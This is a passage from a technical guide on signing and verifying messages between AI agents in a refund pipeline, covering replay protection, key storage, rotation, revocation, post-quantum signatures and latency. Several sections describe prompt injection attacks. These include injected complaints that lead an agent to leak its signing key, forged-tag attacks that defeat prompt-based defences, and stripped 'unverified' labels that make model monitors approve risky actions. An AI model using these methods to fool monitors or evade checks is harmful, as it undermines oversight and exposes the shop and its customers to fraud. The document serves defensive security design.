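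A shared database is simpler for the shop. As with webhook identifiers, the database should accept each nonce only once, and the server should save the nonce and the accepted request in one transaction. Each entry should combine the signing key, the agent's name and the nonce, so that one sender can't use up another's nonces.

### Messages that wait in queues and shared memory

AWS recommends verifying a signature when the receiving agent consumes the message. The shop can also check requests as they enter the queue to discard invalid ones early, but the payments agent still has to run its own check. Anyone with write access to the queue could add or change a request after the first check, and if the signatures weren't kept, the payments agent couldn't tell. A request that was valid at 14:01 may also have expired by 15:01, or the shop may have withdrawn its key.

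Shared memory needs somewhat different rules. Several agents read the refund policy many times a day, so accepting each nonce only once would block every reading after the first. An attacker with write access could also restore last year's policy, which allowed refunds up to $500 and whose signature is still valid. To prevent this, the signed entry needs a version number, and each reader must remember the highest version it has accepted and reject anything lower. The signature should also cover the entry's name. Otherwise the attacker could replace the ordinary policy with a validly signed one for business customers.

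An agent that summarizes several memory entries can sign the summary under its own name and include hashes of the originals. A reader then knows who wrote the summary and can fetch and verify the originals before making a decision that involves money.

### Why ordinary code does the checking

Verifying an Ed25519 signature takes exact arithmetic on very large numbers, which a language model can't do reliably by generating text. The model could call a verification tool, but the wording of the message could influence whether it calls the tool and what it does with the result.

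*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field. Developers solved SQL injection by fixing the structure of a query before inserting the user's text, rather than by getting better at spotting malicious text. Natural language has no grammar that would allow the same fix, so the paper concludes that a layer outside the model has to separate commands from data.

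An attack on a model is also more likely to succeed when the attacker can try repeatedly. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model several releases old, under injection attacks on coding tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in attempts to extract protected information from models. The strongest defences that relied on the model held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed, while a filter on the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. A correct signature verifier also rejects forged messages however many times an attacker tries.

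Code also has an advantage over models in checking what agents decide. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, had a model turn a user's requirements into a signed list of conditions that code could test. The code and a model-based checker then reviewed the same decisions. Of 61 decisions that broke a requirement, the code flagged 48 and the model-based checker flagged 36, and the code raised fewer false alarms. The code's misses came from errors the first model made in the list before it was signed. With a correct list, the code caught every bad decision. These figures come from one small model, Qwen3-8B. A second model produced only four bad decisions, too few for a comparison.

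A model-based checker also uses many tokens. *MIRROR* (2026) describes a scheme that sends a message along several routes and compares the copies in code. The scheme used no extra model tokens, while a model acting as judge used 35 times as many tokens as the unprotected system.

For a request as regular as the $85 refund, the shop could have the code call the refund tool without the model. The model is useful when a message contains something that fixed rules can't interpret, such as a customer's description of the damage.

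### Tags in the prompt

In *FATH*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to build authentication into the prompt. For each query, their program generates five secret tags with an HMAC. One tag marks the user's instruction and another marks text from outside. The prompt directs the model to respond to every instruction it finds, putting its answer to the user between "authorised" tags and everything else between "unauthorised" tags. The program keeps only the authorised part.

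On GPT-3.5, no attack designed with knowledge of the defence succeeded. On the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, such attacks succeeded in 26% to 34% of cases, compared with 60% to 98% without the defence. With the defence, answer quality on Llama 3 fell from 8.31 to 6.73 out of 10, as scored by GPT-3.5.

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. On GPT-3.5, attacks succeeded in 6% to 18% of cases without the secret tags, and in 34% to 56% without the instructions on how to sort the answers. The protection therefore came mostly from the model following those instructions, and less from the secrecy of the tags. The tags are in the prompt, so the model can write them around any text. An attacker doesn't have to guess them if the injected text can get the model to use them.

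Weng, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness on two newer models in *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization*. Their first attack presented the false answer as a fact and told the model to copy it into the authorised part, even if it noticed an injection. On question-answering tasks, this worked in 33% of cases on GPT-5-Chat and 22% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When the aim was to insert a web link, it worked in 5% and 42% of cases, respectively. The second attack told the model to put the false answer in the authorised part and a harmless note about ignored text in the unauthorised part. On question-answering tasks, this worked in 54% of cases on GPT-5-Chat and 49% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

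Weng and colleagues were proposing a rival system, so they had a reason to look for failures in FATH. They also report a case in which FATH stopped an injected calendar entry that two other defences let through. FATH makes attacks harder, but a failure rate near those figures is too high for a payments agent.

Other research suggests that the problem isn't specific to FATH. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to measure which source the model attributed a text to. Text in a user's message that imitated the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that for any reversible way of marking untrusted text, some possible model reacts to the marked text as it would to the original. Whether a marking works therefore depends on an assumption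 about the model that the proof can't establish.

Some evidence suggests that training can help a model resist forged delimiters. *LTBD* (2026) trains a model to recognise special delimiters around trusted and untrusted text. Forged delimiters raised the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B only from 0.00% to 0.48%, but the training data included the same five kinds of forgery as the test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that adaptive attackers bypassed defences trained on fixed sets of attacks, often by imitating system-level instructions.

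Some proposals check messages in code but keep labels in the prompt. *Prompt Fencing* (2025) signs each segment of a prompt together with its source and a trust rating, and a gateway rejects the prompt if a signature is invalid. The code verifies each segment's source, but the model still has to apply the trust rating correctly. *A2AS* (2025) also validates hashes on prompts before the model processes them.

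### Carrying the sender's name outside the text

The checks confirm that the support agent sent the request. Writing "verified sender: support agent" above the text is a poor way to pass this on, because a customer can type the same line and a later summary can omit it.

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, tested the effect of removing such labels. Models acting as safety monitors had to approve or refuse risky actions, each with a note claiming that the action was authorised. When the note no longer said that the claim was unverified, approvals rose from 5% to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B. Ordinary compression of notes for storage, tested with five models, lost the warning's meaning in 36% to 90% of cases. Telling the monitors to reject unverified claims helped with some models, but others stayed vulnerable or began to refuse legitimate requests. Hu recommends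 storing the verification status as structured data attached to the claim.

In the shop, the verification code can create a record for each run that contains the sender, task, order, amount and payee. It stores the record where the model cannot write and gives the model the text separately. When the model proposes a refund, code around the refund tool finds the record by the run's identifier, which the surrounding program supplies, and compares the proposed refund with it. A line in the text saying that it comes from the manager has no effect on this check, because the code never reads the text. *CONTINUITY* (2026) follows the same principle and treats an action proposed by a model only as data until a deterministic verifier admits it.

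If the record goes to another service, that service must verify who wrote it. It should also delete any "verified sender" field that comes from outside before adding its own, since an attacker can use the same field name.

A model may also read text from several senders during one run. Narisetty and colleagues describe a rule from Biba, an older security model, that stops a program from authorising sensitive actions once it has read untrusted data. This rule would block every refund if applied strictly, because each refund starts with text from a customer. The shop can relax the rule by letting the customer's text affect the wording of a reply but requiring the order, amount and payee to match the signed request.

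There is still little evidence on how well such controls resist determined attackers. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a system that checks each tool call against fixed rules, and found that it cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written specifically against Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. They used one small model and one attack template, and they caution against reading much into the result.

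### Refusing, quarantining and asking a person

Agents should fail closed towards one another, just as a webhook receiver should. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, an attacker altered the signed list of requirements in transit between agents in 48 runs. The system halted 47 of them before any worker agent started, and the other ended in a workflow failure without a decision. Their model-based checker failed open in one respect, because the system treated unparseable verdicts as approval.

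Refusing has a price, since an attacker who can alter messages can stop genuine refunds, so the response should fit the failure.

| What the code finds | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Malformed text, unknown key, bad signature or wrong recipient | Refuse and log |
| Nonce already used | Refuse and remove the copy from the queue, since queues sometimes deliver a message twice |
| Valid signature but expired | Refuse and tell the support agent, which can sign a new request if the complaint is still open |
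| Nonce database or key list unavailable | Leave the request in the queue and try again |
| Valid signature from an agent that never orders refunds | Quarantine the message and alert an employee, because someone may control that agent |
| Valid request above the support agent's limit | Ask a person |

Quarantine means storing the message where no agent will read it. If the shop uses an agent to investigate errors, a refused message copied into the log will reach that agent's model with any injected instructions intact. The log should therefore record the reason for the refusal and a hash of the message, but not its text.

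PCM has a middle verdict, "accept-unproven", for messages that pass the other checks but make a claim without enough evidence. Ghosh advises receivers to treat such a claim as only the sender's word. In the shop, an employee would handle any refund that depends on one. A PCM verifier also lists any check it skipped, for example because it had no nonce record, and a receiver must not act on a result with a skipped check.

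The employee who decides on the refund should see the sender, order, amount and payee from the verified record, with the customer's own words shown separately. A summary written by a model could omit that nobody has verified the claim, and the employee might then approve it for the same reason Hu's monitors did.

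## Issuing, protecting and replacing keys

Every check on the $85 request assumes that only the support agent can sign with the key "support-2026-09". The shop has to keep that true from the moment a program generates the key until the last receiver stops accepting it.

### Creating and registering a key

A program should generate the key pair where the signing will happen, so that nobody has to move the private key. Developers often generate the pair on a laptop instead and copy the private key to the server, which can leave other copies in chat messages or backups.

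The key must also be unpredictable. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025) warns that algorithms may protect less than their rated strength if keys come from a poor random source. A private key that has been published gives no protection. Some technical standards print example keys, including the private half, so that programmers can test their code. If a programmer forgets to replace the example key, anyone can sign as the agent. Lumar's *A2A agent card*, a list of checks for websites that publish agents, includes one for cards signed with these test keys.

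The registration program should send the agent a nonce to sign with the new key. This check proves that the agent can use the private key and catches copying errors. An administrator then adds the public key and its dates of use to the key list that receivers consult.

Only the process that installs agents should be able to write to the list. If agents could write to it themselves, an attacker who controlled the stock-keeping agent could add their own key under the support agent's name. If each of 200 agents kept its own pinned list, the lists would need 200 × 199 = 39,800 entries in total, so the shop would keep one signed list of 200 entries or use a certificate authority.

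### Why the model must not be able to read the key

The easiest place to store a private key is in a file on the agent's server. This is a moderate risk for an ordinary refund program, which opens only the files specified in its code. But a language-model agent may have a tool that lets the model read any file or run any command. An attacker could submit a customer complaint with hidden instructions to copy the key file into the reply. If the model follows them, the agent emails the shop's private key to the attacker.

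An attacker who has the support agent's key can sign messages on their own computer weeks later, with new nonces and current timestamps, and every receiver that trusts the key will accept the signatures. If the injected agent can't read its key, the attacker can only make it send requests while the injection lasts, and each request passes through the shop's other code.

A secrets manager stores keys in encrypted form and releases them to authorised programs, but the agent's program then holds the key in memory or in an environment variable, where the model's tools may be able to read it.

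Attackers can also steal keys without prompt injection. *OpenClaw Infostealer Attack*, by the security vendor Bastion, describes malware that copied three files from a user of the OpenClaw agent. One of them, device.json, held the keys for pairing and signing. Bastion writes that a thief could use these keys to impersonate the victim's device.

A much larger exposure came to light on 2 February 2026 at Moltbook, a website where agents post messages. According to NHIMG, which publishes reports on breaches of machine credentials, the code that the site sent to every visitor's browser contained a database key, and the database had no rules restricting which rows a visitor could read. The security company Wiz counted 1.5 million exposed agent tokens. These were bearer tokens, so anyone who found them could have posted as any of those agents, though nobody has publicly identified an attacker who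 did. If the agents had used signing keys instead, the site would have needed to store only the public halves.

### What a signing service should refuse

A signing service is a separate program that holds the private keys and signs for the agents. To request the refund, the support agent's code sends it the recipient, task, order, amount and payee. The service then does the following:

1. It identifies the caller from the caller's certificate or, on the same machine, from the operating system's record of which program is calling. It ignores any name in the request.
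2. It fills in the sender, issue time, expiry, nonce and key identifier itself.
3. It checks the message against the rules for that agent.
4. It builds the canonical form, signs it, records a hash of the message in a log and returns the signature.

The rules in step 3 determine how much an injected agent can do. For the support agent, the service should refuse:

- ready-made bytes or a bare hash, because it can't tell what they mean;
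- any action except a refund request to the payments agent;
- an amount above the agent's limit, or a payee other than the original card;
- a second refund for the same complaint;
- more requests in an hour than the shop's busiest day would explain.

Amazon's Key Management Service (KMS) provides only part of this. It keeps the private key inside Amazon's system and signs through its Sign interface, but it doesn't check whether a refund is legitimate, so a caller with permission can get a signature on any content. Agents should therefore send their requests to the shop's own service, and only that service should have permission to call Sign. AWS recommends alarms for sudden rises in signing volume and for signing by agents that should only verify.

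The service can't check whether the lamp is really broken, so it will sign a request based on a plausible lie. The shop also has to prevent the model's tools from reaching the service. If the model can run commands under the same user account as the agent's code, an injected command can call the service, which identifies the caller as the support agent.

Keeping all the keys in one service makes them easier to guard, but whoever controls the service can sign as every agent. If the service stops, no agent can send a valid message. The shop can run a second copy against outages, though this gives an intruder another target. The program should stay small, with no language model in it, and changing its rules should require two employees. Its log should be kept on a machine that the service's administrators can't alter. The shop can then compare the log with the messages that receivers accepted.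 If an accepted message is missing from the log, someone signed it elsewhere with a stolen key.

### How many agents one key should cover

Suppose a company has 200 agents in eight trust zones of 25, and each agent performs 50 runs a day, or 10,000 runs a day in total. The company replaces long-lived keys every month. Keys for single runs come with certificates that last one hour.

| One key for | What a thief with one key can do | Keys valid at once | New keys per year |
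| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole system | Sign as any of 200 agents | 1 | 12 |
| Each trust zone | Sign as any of 25 agents | 8 | 96 |
| Each agent | Sign as that agent | 200 | 2,400 |
| Each run | Sign as that agent until the certificate expires | About 417 | 3,650,000 |

The first row is the usual shortcut because one key is easy to install everywhere. Zone keys limit the damage from a theft better, but if the support agent shares one with an agent that answers questions about opening hours, an attacker who steals it from that agent can order refunds.

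If each agent has its own key, the receiver can apply that agent's limits. Replacing 2,400 keys a year means six or seven a day, which is too many to do reliably by hand. A separate key for each run lets an investigator trace a message to that run, but is possible only if a program issues the keys, as SPIFFE does.

The authority that signs the hourly certificates still has a long-lived key. NIST notes that anyone who steals it can forge both certificates and the authority's lists of revoked certificates. Short-lived keys therefore move the main risk from 200 agents to one authority, which is an improvement only if the company guards the authority better than it could guard the agents.

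A small organization can sensibly give each agent its own key and keep the keys in a signing service. An attacker who breaks into an agent then finds no key there, and a key stolen from a backup of the service can be used to impersonate only one agent.

A cap on what a key can do limits the loss further. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reported that someone had stolen an API key from a researcher's personal instance. METR wasn't paying for the usage, so cost didn't limit it, and such keys couldn't be given a spending limit. METR recognised the theft after finding that a large increase in usage did not come from one of its evaluations. The stolen key was an access key, but a cap can also limit the loss from a stolen signing key. For example, the payments agent can refuse further refunds under the support agent's key once the day's total reaches, say, $2,000.

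### Replacing a key while messages are waiting

Suppose the receivers download the key list every 24 hours. To replace the support agent's September key without refusing any genuine request, the shop lets the old and new keys overlap:

1. On 1 October at 09:00, the signing service creates "support-2026-10", and the shop adds its public key to the list beside the old one.
2. On 2 October at 10:00, every receiver has the new list, with an hour to spare. The service starts signing with the new key.
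3. On 2 October at 12:05, the last request signed with the old key has expired, counting its two hours of validity and five minutes for differing clocks. The shop removes the old public key from the list and destroys the private key.

If the service switched keys before publishing the new one, receivers would refuse genuine requests for up to 24 hours. If the shop removed the old key at the moment of the switch, receivers that refreshed soon afterwards would refuse requests already in the queue.

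Amazon's advice on rotating signing keys is inconsistent. Its guidance for agents recommends automatic rotation in KMS, but AWS's *Rotate Amazon KMS keys* explains that this works only for symmetric encryption keys, where the service holds every version and chooses the right one when it decrypts. Operators have to replace signing key pairs and HMAC keys themselves by creating a new key and switching to it. This makes sense for signatures because receivers may hold copies of the public key, and a silent change would make every new signature fail verification. A company that follows only the guidance for agents may wrongly believe that Amazon is replacing its signing keys.

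In another guide, AWS advises against rotating KMS keys unless a regulation or contract requires it, because the service's design already reduces the risks that rotation addresses. This is a fair argument about copying, since an attacker can hardly copy a key that never leaves Amazon's system. Rotation also doesn't stop an attacker who has gained permission to call Sign if that permission carries over to the new key. Replacing a key kept in a file, however, makes a stolen copy useless even if nobody has noticed the theft. Even with KMS, the shop should practise replacing keys a few times a year, because it may one day have to do so in a hurry.

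### Withdrawing a stolen key

After a theft, the shop can't let the old and new keys overlap. It removes the old public key from the list at once, but a receiver keeps accepting that key until it next downloads the list. If the payments agent downloads the list daily at 14:59 and the shop removes the key at 15:00, the agent will accept forged requests until 14:59 the next day. If download times are spread evenly, the average delay is 12 hours. The exposure also includes the time before anyone notices the theft.

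| Situation | Monthly keys, 24-hour cache | One-hour certificates, new key each time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The thief copies a key once and nobody notices | Until the next replacement takes effect, about a month | At most 65 minutes |
| The shop notices after six hours and removes the key half an hour later | Up to 30.5 hours | At most 65 minutes, long over by then |
| The thief still controls the agent's machine | Until the shop removes the thief and withdraws the key | Until the shop removes the thief and the authority stops issuing certificates |

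The 65 minutes are the certificate's one-hour lifetime plus the five-minute clock allowance. The window stays this short only if each new certificate comes with a new key pair. An agent sends its certificate with its messages, so if renewal keeps the same key pair, the thief can copy each new certificate from those messages and use it with the stolen key.

One-hour certificates can also expire while a request waits in a queue. For example, the support agent might sign a request at 14:01 with a certificate that expires at 14:30, and the payments agent might collect it at 15:01. The shop can check that the certificate was still valid at the arrival time recorded by the queue service, provided senders can't set that time. The request's own issue time is less reliable because a thief can write any time there. Otherwise, the shop can issue three-hour certificates and replace them every hour, so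 that each request expires before its certificate does. This raises the exposure to three hours and five minutes.

With long-lived keys, the shop can shorten the cache time. If 200 receivers downloaded the list every five minutes, the server would handle 57,600 requests a day, fewer than one per second. But receivers would then run out of valid keys within five minutes of a server failure. The shop could let them use an old list for up to an hour during an outage, so an attacker who blocked the downloads could use a stolen key for at most an extra hour. The usual mistake is to let receivers keep the old list for as long as the server is unreachable, because the attacker can then use the stolen key for as long as the downloads are blocked.

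### Old signatures and leftover copies

NIST treats everything signed with a disclosed key as suspect, unless something other than the signature shows that a message existed before the theft. For example, a receiver that has held a message since day 1 may still trust it if the theft happened on day 15. A date inside the message doesn't help, because the thief can write any date. The payments agent should therefore record when it accepted each request, in a log that other agents can't edit. An employee should review the entries in shared memory that carry the stolen key's signature and have the correct ones signed again with the new key.

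NIST recommends writing the recovery plan in advance. The plan should include an inventory of all keys and their locations, the people to notify, how to obtain new keys, and a check that every affected key was replaced. The inventory is the part most likely to be missing when an organization needs it. These recommendations come from a draft revision (Barker and Barker, 2025) published on 5 December 2025 and open for comment until 5 February 2026, so the wording may change.

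Once the shop has stopped using a private key, it should destroy every copy, including those in backups and server images. After the theft at METR, staff made images of the affected instance and the researcher's laptop for investigation, and replaced all the credentials present. An image preserves any key on the machine, and only withdrawing the key makes that copy harmless. The shop keeps the old public key, with its dates of use, to check signatures in later disputes.

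### History: the signing key stolen from Microsoft

The best-documented theft of a signing key came to light in 2023 and involved no AI agents. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the official US investigation, attributes the attack to Storm-0558, a group linked to the Chinese government. The group broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and took 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

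Microsoft's login system gives each user a signed token, and the mail servers accept a token if its signature verifies. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, and signed its own tokens. Several failures made the old key so useful:

- Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced consumer keys by hand, and stopped entirely in 2021 after a major outage linked to that process. No alarm reported the age of keys still in use.
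- The key should have opened only consumer mailboxes. But Microsoft published its consumer and business keys in one list, and its software didn't check which kind of account a key belonged to. The payments agent would make the same error if it verified a signature without checking which agent owns the key.
- Microsoft didn't detect the forged tokens itself. The State Department noticed unusual access in a log that was available only to customers with a premium licence.

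Microsoft investigated 46 explanations for the theft but still didn't know how or when it happened. In September 2023 it published a theory that the key had leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a failed program's memory. It soon realised that it had found no dump containing the key, but didn't correct its statement until March 2024. Microsoft suspects, without specific evidence, that the theft was linked to an intrusion between April and August 2021. If that is right, the group held a working key for at least 22 months.

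After invalidating the key, Microsoft also had to clear cached data in several other systems to cancel the credentials derived from it. The Board dates the invalidation to 24 June and the discovery of the forged tokens to 26 June, so the exact sequence is unclear.

The Board judged the intrusion preventable. It recommends that large cloud providers replace keys automatically (for example, monthly), store them in isolation and limit each key to a single customer. It also recommends that they log all access to private keys and keep the logs for at least two years after a key expires. They would also record every token they issue and reject any that isn't on record, as Google does where it can. The Board relied on Microsoft for much of the internal detail, but it also interviewed other cloud providers, and at least one of them already used each measure it recommends.

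### Moving to post-quantum signatures

A sufficiently large quantum computer could work out an Ed25519 or RSA private key from the public key. IETF's *ML-DSA Security Considerations* (2026), a draft from March, notes that no such computer is believed to exist. The danger for signatures is that someone forges new messages under a public key that receivers still trust, whereas an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. A refund request that expired in 2026 is therefore not at risk, but a certificate authority's key that receivers still trust in fifteen years might be.

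NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024) specifies a replacement, ML-DSA, in three strengths. It rests on a different mathematical problem, which researchers believe quantum computers can't solve efficiently. The main practical change is size:

| Scheme | Public key, bytes | Signature, bytes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ed25519 | 32 | 64 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 |
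| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 |

A single ML-DSA signature on a refund request makes little difference, although it would be larger than the request. The extra size matters when signatures or keys accumulate. A delegation chain with a root and four hops carries five signatures, totaling 320 bytes with Ed25519 and 12,100 with ML-DSA-44. A list of 200 public keys grows from 6.4 to 262 kilobytes. HTTP signatures travel in headers, and many web servers by default refuse a header line longer than about eight kilobytes. One ML-DSA-65 signature encoded as Base64 fills more than half of that, and two don't fit.

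An ML-DSA private key can be stored as a 32-byte seed, so private keys don't have to take more room. The help desk can keep using HMAC-SHA-256 for its webhooks, since no known quantum attack breaks it when the secret is long and random.

The shop can use the overlapping replacement described above, because its list already records an algorithm for each key. It adds an ML-DSA key under a new identifier, waits until all receivers have refreshed the list and have software that supports ML-DSA, and then switches. For a transition period, the support agent might sign each request with both schemes. The receiver then has to require both signatures, because if it accepted either one alone, an attacker who can break Ed25519 could forge that signature and leave out the ML-DSA one.

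The keys that are hardest to replace should move to a new algorithm first. NIST notes that when a root authority's key is compromised, everyone who relies on it must install a new one, usually through expensive physical procedures. The same applies to a registry fingerprint that many companies have pinned. Certificates that last an hour can wait, because the shop can change their algorithm within a day once the authority and the receivers support it.

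## What signing costs in latency, throughput and upkeep

Replacing a key is an occasional job, but the shop's agents sign and verify every message they exchange. The arithmetic takes well under a millisecond per message, which is negligible when a model takes seconds to answer. Fetching keys over a network takes far longer. The largest expense is probably staff time spent on expired certificates, wrong clocks and genuine messages that fail a check.

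### Measured times

*terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports timings for a web server that verifies signed requests from agents. *Secure and Trustful Cross-domain Communication with Decentralized Identifiers in 5G and Beyond* (Dinh-Tuan, Rodriguez Garzon and Fu, 2025) reports timings for messages between components of a 5G network, sent with DIDComm, a protocol that signs and encrypts each message with keys from decentralised identifiers. The table lists these results with timings of systems described earlier. A microsecond (µs) is a thousandth of a millisecond. Every team used its own hardware, so the timings show orders of magnitude but can't be used to rank the systems.

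| Source | What the test timed | Time | Hardware and software | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McCann | One Ed25519 signature; one verification | 33 µs; 41 µs | Apple M-series processor, Erlang | Not stated |
| Chowdhury | One Ed25519 verification | 120 µs | One virtual core of a 2.1 GHz Xeon, Node.js | 392 bytes of signature headers |
| *CONTINUITY* | Verifying a chain of signed steps; the whole process up to the final action | 4.21 ms; 7.17 ms | Linux machine, Python | 8.1 KiB for one step, 49.4 KiB for 20 |
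| Dinh-Tuan and colleagues | One message from sender to receiver over TLS; DIDComm version 1; version 2 | 5 ms; 44 ms; 158 ms | Intel i7-8550U, Python (version 1) and JavaScript (version 2) | 23,643 bytes |
| Alshammari and Bahsi | Checking a signed log of 1,200 records, twice | 583 ms | Intel i7-13700H, Python | About 1.3 MB |
| Xu and colleagues | Authenticating an agent through a blockchain; registering one | About 6.5 s; 15.37 s | 24-core Xeon virtual machine, Python | 1.23 KB per credential |

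Most of the longer times come from work other than computing or checking signatures. Xu and colleagues' program spends most of its 6.5 seconds waiting for the blockchain to reply. When McCann's installer checks a package, unpacking the outer archive takes 259 µs, as long as six signature verifications.

Alshammari and Bahsi's 583 ms is an exception, because signature checks make up more than four fifths of it. Their verifier reads the whole log twice and checks two signatures per record each time, which comes to 4,800 signatures at about 103 µs each. That time per signature is close to Chowdhury's figure from a different machine. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) reports similar times for ECDSA, an older signature scheme, with about 102 µs to sign and 89 µs to verify on an eight-core machine.

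The table leaves out figures that nobody measured. Dalugoda writes that verifying a ten-hop delegation chain takes under 2 ms and that the token takes up 4 to 8 KB, but reports no benchmark. The time is plausible, since the token carries eleven signatures and verifying them at 120 µs each takes 1.3 ms. McCann writes that signing takes single-digit microseconds, but his own table lists 33 µs. He also writes that npm's Sigstore check takes 100 to 500 ms per package, but cites no source.

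### A budget for twelve messages

Suppose one refund, from the complaint to the customer's confirmation, involves twelve signed messages, each leading to one model call. At 33 µs to sign and 120 µs to verify, the cryptography takes 12 × 153 = 1,836 µs, or about 1.8 ms. The signing and verification times come from different machines. Using only times from Chowdhury's server, which took 42 µs to sign a receipt, would give 1.9 ms.

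For the model calls, *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) reports that an agent running on GPT-5.5 averaged 3.75 seconds per step over 277 steps. The benchmarks leave out some of the shop's costs, so two rows below are assumptions.

| Item | One message | Twelve messages | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signing | 33 µs | 0.4 ms | McCann's measurement |
| Verification | 120 µs | 1.4 ms | Chowdhury's measurement |
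| Network call to the signing service | 5 ms | 60 ms | Assumption |
| Writing the nonce to a database | 2 ms | 24 ms | Assumption |
| Fetching the sender's key every time | 35 ms | 420 ms | Chowdhury's time for one fetch |
| Model call | 3.75 s | 45 s | Measurement in *SAFETY SENTRY* |

Without the key fetches, signing adds about 86 ms, or 0.2%, to the 45 seconds. Fetching keys for every message raises that to about half a second, or 1.1%. Chowdhury's server fetched each sender's keys only once, from the same machine, so the 420 ms applies to a badly written receiver rather than to his. Fetching from another company's server could take longer than 35 ms.

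Model calls vary in how long they take. *ChannelGuard* (2026) gives averages of 2.4 to 7.9 seconds for GPT-5, an older model, depending on the agent's role. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model running on the researchers' own graphics cards took 1.2 seconds to judge one action. Even if all twelve calls were that fast, they would take 14.4 seconds in total, and 86 ms would be 0.6% of that.

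A test of complete tasks gave a similar result. *MAGIQ* (2026) compares SAGA, an existing system for controlling access between agents, with a new one that uses post-quantum cryptography. SAGA added 0.165 seconds per task and the new system added 0.176 seconds, whichever model the agents used. The new system's added time was under 2% of the total in every case.

To speed up its pipeline, the shop should look first at any checks that use a model. The guard tested in *SAFETY SENTRY* is a model and adds 1.57 seconds to each step, about as much as 10,000 signed messages would. *Agent-Sentry* avoids most of this delay by sending only 3.1% of decisions to a model and settling the rest in ordinary code. Its checks take an average of 0.073 seconds per run, compared with 2.4 seconds when the model judges everything.

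### Key lookups

Dinh-Tuan and colleagues show how much latency repeated lookups add in a working system. Their software for DIDComm version 2 had no cache, so the sender and receiver each looked up both parties' key documents for every message, at about 29 ms per document. These four lookups took 116 of the 158 ms. The remaining 42 ms is close to the 44 ms of version 1, whose software looks up the keys once, when two parties first connect.

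The two versions are hard to compare cleanly because the team ran them in different programming languages and averaged only ten runs. The timings within version 2 are clear enough, though. Lookups took 84% of the sender's processing time and 94% of the receiver's. They went to a copy of the ledger on the same machine, and a remote ledger would have been slower.

The remedy is to keep each key in memory after the first lookup. At 20 messages a second from one sender, a five-minute cache replaces 6,000 lookups with one. A longer cache avoids few additional lookups and gives someone with a stolen key more time to use it.

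In an early version of Chowdhury's server, two identical signed requests could both succeed if the sender's key was not cached and both arrived while the server was fetching it. The corrected server prevents this by reserving the nonce before it starts the fetch. However, a forged request could then use up a genuine nonce unless the server releases the reservation when the signature fails. The refund pipeline avoids both problems through its order of checks and its nonce database.

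### When throughput matters more than latency

Latency is the delay to one message, and throughput is the number of messages a system handles per second. The two can behave quite differently. Xu and colleagues' full protocol took about 13.5 seconds whether one pair of agents ran it or 50 pairs ran it at once, while throughput rose from 0.07 to 3.25 runs per second. The agents were mostly waiting, which takes little processor time.

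Verifying a signature keeps the processor busy, so messages that arrive together compete for it. Chowdhury measured this on one core that ran both the server and the program generating the requests:

| What the server did with each request | Added delay, ms | Requests per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answered it without any checks | 0 | 15,892 |
| Applied its access rules to an unsigned request | 0.015 | 8,920 |
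| Verified one signature | 0.201 | 3,027 |
| Also signed a receipt and logged it | 0.339 | 2,424 |
| Also verified a delegation token | 0.494 | 1,846 |
| Also verified a payment voucher | 0.650 | 1,438 |
| Refused a forged signature | 0.212 | 3,554 |

The unchecked server did almost nothing, so any added work would have slowed it sharply. The fall from 15,892 to 3,027 requests a second amounts to about 0.27 ms of extra processor time per request. If the shop's server already used 5 ms per request, for instance to parse a complaint and query the database, the check would cut its capacity from 200 requests a second to about 190.

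The refund pipeline would not come near these limits either. At its peak of 20 messages a second, verification would use less than 1% of one core. If a server passed on 3,000 verified messages a second and each needed a 3.75-second model call, more than 11,000 calls would be in progress at once, so the shop would exhaust its budget for model calls long before it ran short of processors for signatures.

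Throughput matters where no model limits how fast messages are processed, such as at a gateway that checks messages for thousands of agents, in a stream of sensor readings, or in an audit that verifies a year of old messages.

An attacker could also overload a server with forged requests. On Chowdhury's server, 3,554 of them a second kept one core fully busy. Each carried 458 bytes of signature headers, so the attacker would need to send only about 13 megabits of headers per second, which many home connections can manage. A server can make this harder by refusing expired messages, unknown keys and nonces already on record before doing any cryptography, and by limiting the number of requests per sender. It should also refuse senders outside its list before fetching any keys, or each forged request could trigger a 35 ms lookup as well.

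Even if verification on Chowdhury's server took no time, each signed request would still need about 210 µs, so throughput would rise only from 3,027 to roughly 4,800 requests per second. To speed up verification, Chowdhury suggests using a native library (one compiled for the processor) or spreading the work over several threads. Adding cores is usually simpler because it speeds up all the work for each request.

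A program can check many Ed25519 signatures in one combined calculation, which takes roughly half as long per signature for a large batch. If the combined check fails, the program has to test the signatures separately to find the bad one, so an attacker can remove the benefit by including one forgery in each batch. Waiting for a batch to fill also delays the first message in it. Batching suits an audit but isn't worth the trouble for the refund queue.

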